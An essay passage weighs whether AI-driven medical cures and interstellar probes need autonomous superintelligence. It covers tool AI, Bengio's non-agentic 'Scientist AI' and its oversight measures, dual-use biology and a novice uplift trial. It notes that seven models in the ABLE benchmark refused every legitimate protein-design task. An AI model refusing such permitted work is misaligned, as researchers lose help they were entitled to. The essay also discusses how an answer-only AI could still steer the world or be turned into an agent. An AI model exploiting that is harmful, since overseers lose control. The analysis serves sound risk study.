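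Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American industrial records instead of new designs and gets a much slower result. It estimates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. Starting from today's economy, electricity supply would take about four years to double and two more to double again. The calculation omits the most important limit, which is that robots and computer chips need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Binder says these may grow more slowly than the power supply. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

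If even the slower version happened, energy would stop being the main obstacle to a starship within a couple of decades. To push a 1,000-tonne ship at a hundredth of Earth's gravitational acceleration, a laser would need a 15-terawatt beam, nearly as much power as the world now uses. The ship would take almost ten years to reach 0.1c. Binder calculates that his panels would produce 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, and the beam would use well under 1% of that.

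Focusing the beam would be much harder. Light spreads out as it travels, and the ship would be almost half a light year away by the end of the push, so both the laser array and the sail would have to be around 100 kilometres wide. If the sail were as light per square metre as Starshot's, it would weigh nearly 800 tonnes and leave about 200 tonnes for everything else, including a way to stop.

### What more intelligence would shorten

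| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Almost all of the work | The voyage |
| Designing a sail | The search for patterns and materials | Making large sheets and testing them in a strong beam |
| Building a laser array | Control software and cheaper production methods | Factories, construction and tests at increasing power |
| Developing a fusion engine | Simulation and plasma control | Building, firing and rebuilding prototypes |
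| Making a ship last for decades | Predictions of how parts wear out | Watching real parts wear out |

The problem in the last row is similar to that of slow clinical trials. To find out whether a ship's life support will last 42 years, engineers can test 42 copies for a year each, but a part that fails in its thirtieth year will pass every test. They can speed up some kinds of wear with heat or radiation, but such tests can mislead, as surrogate endpoints can. A ship that could repair itself would make this less of a problem, since it could survive unforeseen faults.

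Gram-scale probes are much easier to improve because, once the laser exists, each probe costs little and engineers can launch one every day. At 0.2c, a probe passes the orbit of Neptune in less than a day, so they would soon know whether sails tear or drift out of the beam. But data from Proxima Centauri would arrive 25 years after launch.

Suppose people would need 30 years to design and build the laser and the probes, and AI with robots could do it in three. The first pictures would then arrive after 28 years instead of 55, because the flight and the signal back to Earth would still take 25 years. Doing the work ten times faster would only roughly halve the total wait. It is therefore much easier to defend a prediction that probes will launch within a few years of powerful AI than a prediction that they will arrive in that time. A crewed ship is harder still, because engineers would also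 need evidence that people can live in it for decades.

### Launch now or wait?

A ship that leaves early may lose the race to a faster one that leaves later. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy worked out when to stop waiting, in a paper on what he called the incentive trap of progress. Suppose the speed of the best ship grows by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year then shortens the trip by that percentage, so it pays as long as the trip becomes more than a year shorter. The best time to leave comes when

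travel time = 1 ÷ yearly growth in speed

If speeds grow by 2% a year, people should leave once the trip time falls to 50 years. The table starts from the 75,000 years Voyager 1 would need.

| Yearly growth in speed | Best wait | Trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 660 years | 100 years | 760 years |
| 2% | 370 years | 50 years | 420 years |
| 10% | 90 years | 10 years | 100 years |

By this calculation, Fermi Explorer should not launch, since a ship that left centuries later would still arrive more than 70,000 years earlier. Philip Johnston, who leads the group, acknowledged this to GeekWire: "We'll be the first to leave, and the last to arrive." The launch matters more to him than the arrival because he wants to draw attention to why humanity has seen no aliens. *SETI in 2022* (2024) summarises a related argument that the first alien probes to reach a star system may be the most advanced,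 because they overtook probes launched earlier.

Rapid progress from AI would weaken the case for launching a slow ship now, because a much faster one might be only a few years away. But speeds cannot keep growing steadily, since no ship can outrun light, and there is less to gain by waiting as ships get faster. A ship at 0.1c takes 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, so one launched ten years later would arrive first if it could travel faster than about 0.13c. If the first probe could already travel at 0.2c, the later one would need to reach almost 0.4c.

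## Whether the cures can be had without the dangers

The forecasts of rapid cures and early starships rely on AI that can do almost any mental work and carry out long projects with little supervision. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the same abilities. If safer kinds of AI could find the cures, nobody would have to decide how much risk of catastrophe the cures justify.

### Tools instead of agents

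In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants developers to stop short of AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. An auction-bidding program acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo plays the board game Go brilliantly but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more care. Aguirre calls everything short of the full combination "Tool AI", which covers narrow AI and also very capable general systems that only answer questions.

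In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre argues that biologists and chemists need powerful tools, not AI that replaces them. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by relying on such tools. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but doesn't estimate how much longer. If a cure for cancer came ten years later, about 97 million more people would die of it in the meantime. Counting only lives, relying on tools would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points to make up for those deaths.

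Aguirre also wants developers to state how likely a system is to escape its limits and to justify the number, ideally with a mathematical proof. Programmers can write such proofs for short programs, but not yet for anything as large as a modern language model.

Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, so their proposals are not independent. Hers needs no new kind of AI. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she says that AI's medical successes come from scientists who build small models for one problem from carefully prepared data. Some of these models help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Besides better data, new rules and money for unprofitable drugs, *The Roadmap Forward* proposes:

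- more prevention and screening, including vaccines against cancer-causing viruses and scans for heavy smokers
- "platform" trials, which test several drugs against one comparison group
- CAR-T therapy made from donors' cells, which could cut its price from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000

A platform trial can test several drugs with fewer patients by comparing them all with one shared group. With 300 people in each group, testing four drugs in separate trials takes 2,400 patients, while testing them in one platform trial takes 1,500.

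Javorsky also said medicine had not yet cured any complex chronic disease. The podcast's producers at the Center for Humane Technology corrected her, citing hepatitis C and some leukaemias. The correction helps her case, since researchers developed those cures without superintelligence.

She complains that companies will spend more than $540 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. Her plan would be cheap by comparison. But investors who stopped building data centres would not necessarily pay for cancer research instead.

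Her approach gives up the chance that much better AI would find what human scientists miss. Marcus, who agrees with most of her essay, thinks she underrates that chance. He wants AI that reasons far better about chemistry, physics and biology, though such AI would not have to act on its own.

### An AI that explains but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, has a plan for that kind of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions.

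Research with such a system would go round in a cycle:

1. The AI studies the data and gives each competing theory a probability.
2. It suggests experiments that would help most in choosing between the theories.
3. People check the suggestions, run the experiments and add the results to the data.

To choose experiments, the AI would estimate their *information gain*:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

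Suppose a tumour has stopped responding to a drug, either because the drug's target has mutated or because the cells have found another way to grow, and the two explanations are equally likely. An experiment can't help choose between them if both predict the same result. But if a positive result has a 90% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, getting one raises the first explanation's probability from 50% to 90%. A second positive result, from an independent experiment of the same quality, would raise it to about 99%. The first experiment is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

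This could lead to a cure if it helped researchers find the right target sooner. People would still have to make the drug and test it in patients. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the general system to train narrower ones that each cover only one field.

Critics have long argued that a system that only answers questions can still influence the world through its answers. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, may cause customers to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues propose that the AI answer as if nobody would read its prediction, and that a second copy judge whether releasing the answer could do harm. The AI would also keep no memory between questions, so it would have more difficulty pursuing a long-term plan.

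These measures do not stop someone else from turning the system into an agent. A user could ask it for a plan, carry out the first step, report the result and ask again, or write a program that does this automatically. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge the danger. Their paper is a research plan, so it cannot show whether Scientist AI would be as good at science as an agent.

### What human approval would cost

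The optimists' case for autonomy starts with the number of researchers. Amodei's "virtual biologists" would add millions of them, while tools only help existing scientists. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, doubling every scientist's output would at first make technology advance about 1.7 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 21.5 times the effort. Tools would therefore have to make scientists many times more productive to produce a compressed century.

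However, keeping people in charge would not slow medical experiments much. Suppose an experiment on cells takes 14 days and a scientist needs one more day to check the AI's next proposal. A laboratory could then complete 243 rounds in ten years instead of 261. In the software research that would lead to superintelligence, where a test may take five minutes, the same day's wait would make each round almost 300 times slower.

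The number of experiments is a bigger problem. If a million virtual biologists each proposed one experiment every fortnight, they would produce about 26 million proposals a year. Checking them all would take more than 100,000 scientists, each reviewing one per working day. That is about a fifth of the life scientists in the United States. But someone would also have to carry out the 26 million experiments, so a shortage of people to do them will probably limit research before the need for approval does. If robots improve enough to do this work, autonomy will become much more valuable and the optimists' argument will be much stronger.

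### General and specialised models compared

Optimists can also point out that general models now do work that once needed specialised ones. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their large general model with Biology-Instruction, a smaller language model built for biology. Both learned from the same biological data, though the team had rewritten it in more fluent language for the general model. The 21 tasks included predicting a protein's stability and what a stretch of DNA does. The general model did better on 17 of them and averaged 52.5 points, against 39.2 for the specialised one.

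Two tasks account for nearly half of the difference, and without them the lead falls to about eight points. The developers tested their own model, and the model it beat was not a purpose-built predictor like AlphaFold. Even so, the result suggests that a large general model can get more out of the same data.

On SciReasoner, a scientific reasoning test, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 13.6. All three are strong general models, so Intern-S1-Pro's extra scientific training probably made much of the difference. That fits Javorsky's view that good data matters most.

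Neither test required a model to run a project by itself. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) comes closer, with language models operating Rosetta, an established protein design program, and improving their designs step by step. The study compared them with ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen, specialised models that produce a design in a single run. No method was best for every protein shape, and the specialised models cost almost nothing to run by comparison.

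*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan et al., 2026) tested whether 15 general models could use tools such as ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3. The models had to find protein structures, generate new sequences and check the designs. Seven refused every task. The others' results varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro doing best. The researchers concluded that such models could make protein design much easier but were inconsistent at planning. Developers have since released stronger models, so the weakness in planning may not last.

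Studies of this kind are hard to combine because they use different tasks and scoring methods, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025). But they support general AI more than autonomous AI. A general model that answers a biologist's questions, or runs a design program while she watches, could still count as a tool under Aguirre's scheme.

### Knowledge that heals and harms

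Making AI less autonomous reduces the danger that it will pursue goals of its own, but does much less to stop people from misusing the knowledge it provides. Biologists call knowledge *dual use* when it can be used to help or harm people. For example, doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and some of the skills needed to make those viruses would also help someone make a dangerous one.

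Narrow AI has the same problem. Javorsky lists predicting toxic side effects among the best uses of AI. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed the aim of a drug design program that normally avoided toxic molecules. The program, which was neither general nor autonomous, took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would have been much harder than listing them.

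Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Arc Institute, a research centre in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for its genetic model Evo. In 2025 its scientists and colleagues at Stanford used Evo to design working viruses that attack bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The exclusion did not prevent this work, but it would make Evo less helpful to someone developing a vaccine against a human virus.

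General models cover many fields, so their developers rely more on refusals. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but it was assessing its own product, and a small error could have serious consequences. Refusals also hinder cancer research, as the early blocks on Fable 5 showed.

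Giving approved scientists fuller access would reduce this drawback, though someone would have to check who they are and prevent theft of the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre supports human control, along with legal liability and limits on access. Tools would need such limits even if nobody built superintelligence.

Faster design may also help attackers sooner than patients, because attackers would not need to run clinical trials. But they face the same laboratory difficulties as other people, and a randomised trial has measured how much AI helps with those.

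### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

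| Result | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The results were compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. The difference in growing cells, one of the three core tasks, could also have been due to chance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

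AI helped people get started. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The beginners in the trial still lacked practical skill, even with AI help. That is mildly reassuring about untrained terrorists, but discouraging for anyone who hopes to multiply the scientific workforce by giving beginners an AI instructor. The trial is little guide to how much AI can help experienced biologists cure or cause disease. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is also weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026.

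### A starship as a weapon

A starship would endanger anyone in its path, whether engineers designed it with narrow AI, with superintelligence or by hand. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries the energy of roughly 100,000 megatons of TNT, about 2,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

Such a ship would be an awkward weapon. If it took ten years to reach full speed, it would first have to travel about half a light year away to have enough room to accelerate back toward Earth. Its engine would use terawatts of power, which telescopes could probably detect years before the impact. If it approached with its engine off, though, it would get from Neptune's orbit to Earth in less than two days.

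A launch laser is a more immediate worry. A one-gram Starshot probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would carry only as much energy as about 430 tonnes of TNT, but the 100-gigawatt laser used to launch it could threaten satellites as soon as it worked. Other countries would want a say in where the laser pointed.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case against expansion in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. He argues that space technology has already made the world more dangerous, because the rocket technology used to launch satellites also lets countries deliver nuclear weapons within half an hour. Anyone who learns to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Deudney expects distant settlements to grow apart from Earth, become hard to govern and perhaps go to war with it. He would delay settling space and concentrate on using it to protect Earth,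 for example by monitoring the climate.

The usual reply, which Hawking made for years, is that humanity could survive a disaster on one world if people also lived on others. This protection would be strongest against disasters that stay on one planet, such as a pandemic, and would require settlements that can survive without supplies from Earth. It would be weaker against hostile AI or a war between worlds, which could spread to the settlements. Early settlements would therefore bring some of the dangers Deudney describes before they offered much protection.

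### Which goals narrow AI could reach

| Goal | Does it look reachable with narrow AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cure one more type of cancer | Yes | Researchers have done this before without AI |
| Long-term survival for most patients | Yes, but slowly in poorer countries | Better screening, treatment and access would all help |
| Cut cancer deaths by 95% | Not within a decade | Even steady progress would take about a century |
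| End cancer altogether | No | Nobody knows how to prevent every case |
| Send another probe like Voyager 1 | Yes | The technology exists |
| Send a gram-scale probe at 0.2c | Probably | The laser needs money and engineering more than autonomous AI |
| Send a crewed ship at 0.1c | Not soon | It needs far more industry |
| Send self-replicating probes | No | They have to work without human help |

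The estimate for a 95% cut starts from Amodei's trend, in which cancer death rates fall by 2% a year. If narrow AI sped up the decline to 3% a year, about what the forecast by the head of Novartis would suggest, a 95% fall would still take 98 years. General AI might do better, but it would have to shorten trials and improve prevention as well as find drugs. Ending cancer altogether would need a breakthrough that nobody can yet describe, so there is no good reason to assume autonomous AI would achieve it either.

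A crewed ship depends more on industry than on how clever its designers are. If energy supply grew by 2% a year, it would take about 220 years for the 15-terawatt launch beam to need only 1% of the supply. Robots that build more robots could expand the supply much faster, but only by taking over most of the work that people now supervise.

Self-replicating probes cannot remain under human control in Aguirre's sense. A probe at Proxima Centauri would wait almost eight and a half years for a reply from Earth. A fly-by probe could use simple programs to point its camera and send pictures home, but one that had to mine an unfamiliar asteroid, repair itself and build working copies would need to solve problems its designers had not foreseen, and nobody on Earth could stop it in time if it went wrong.
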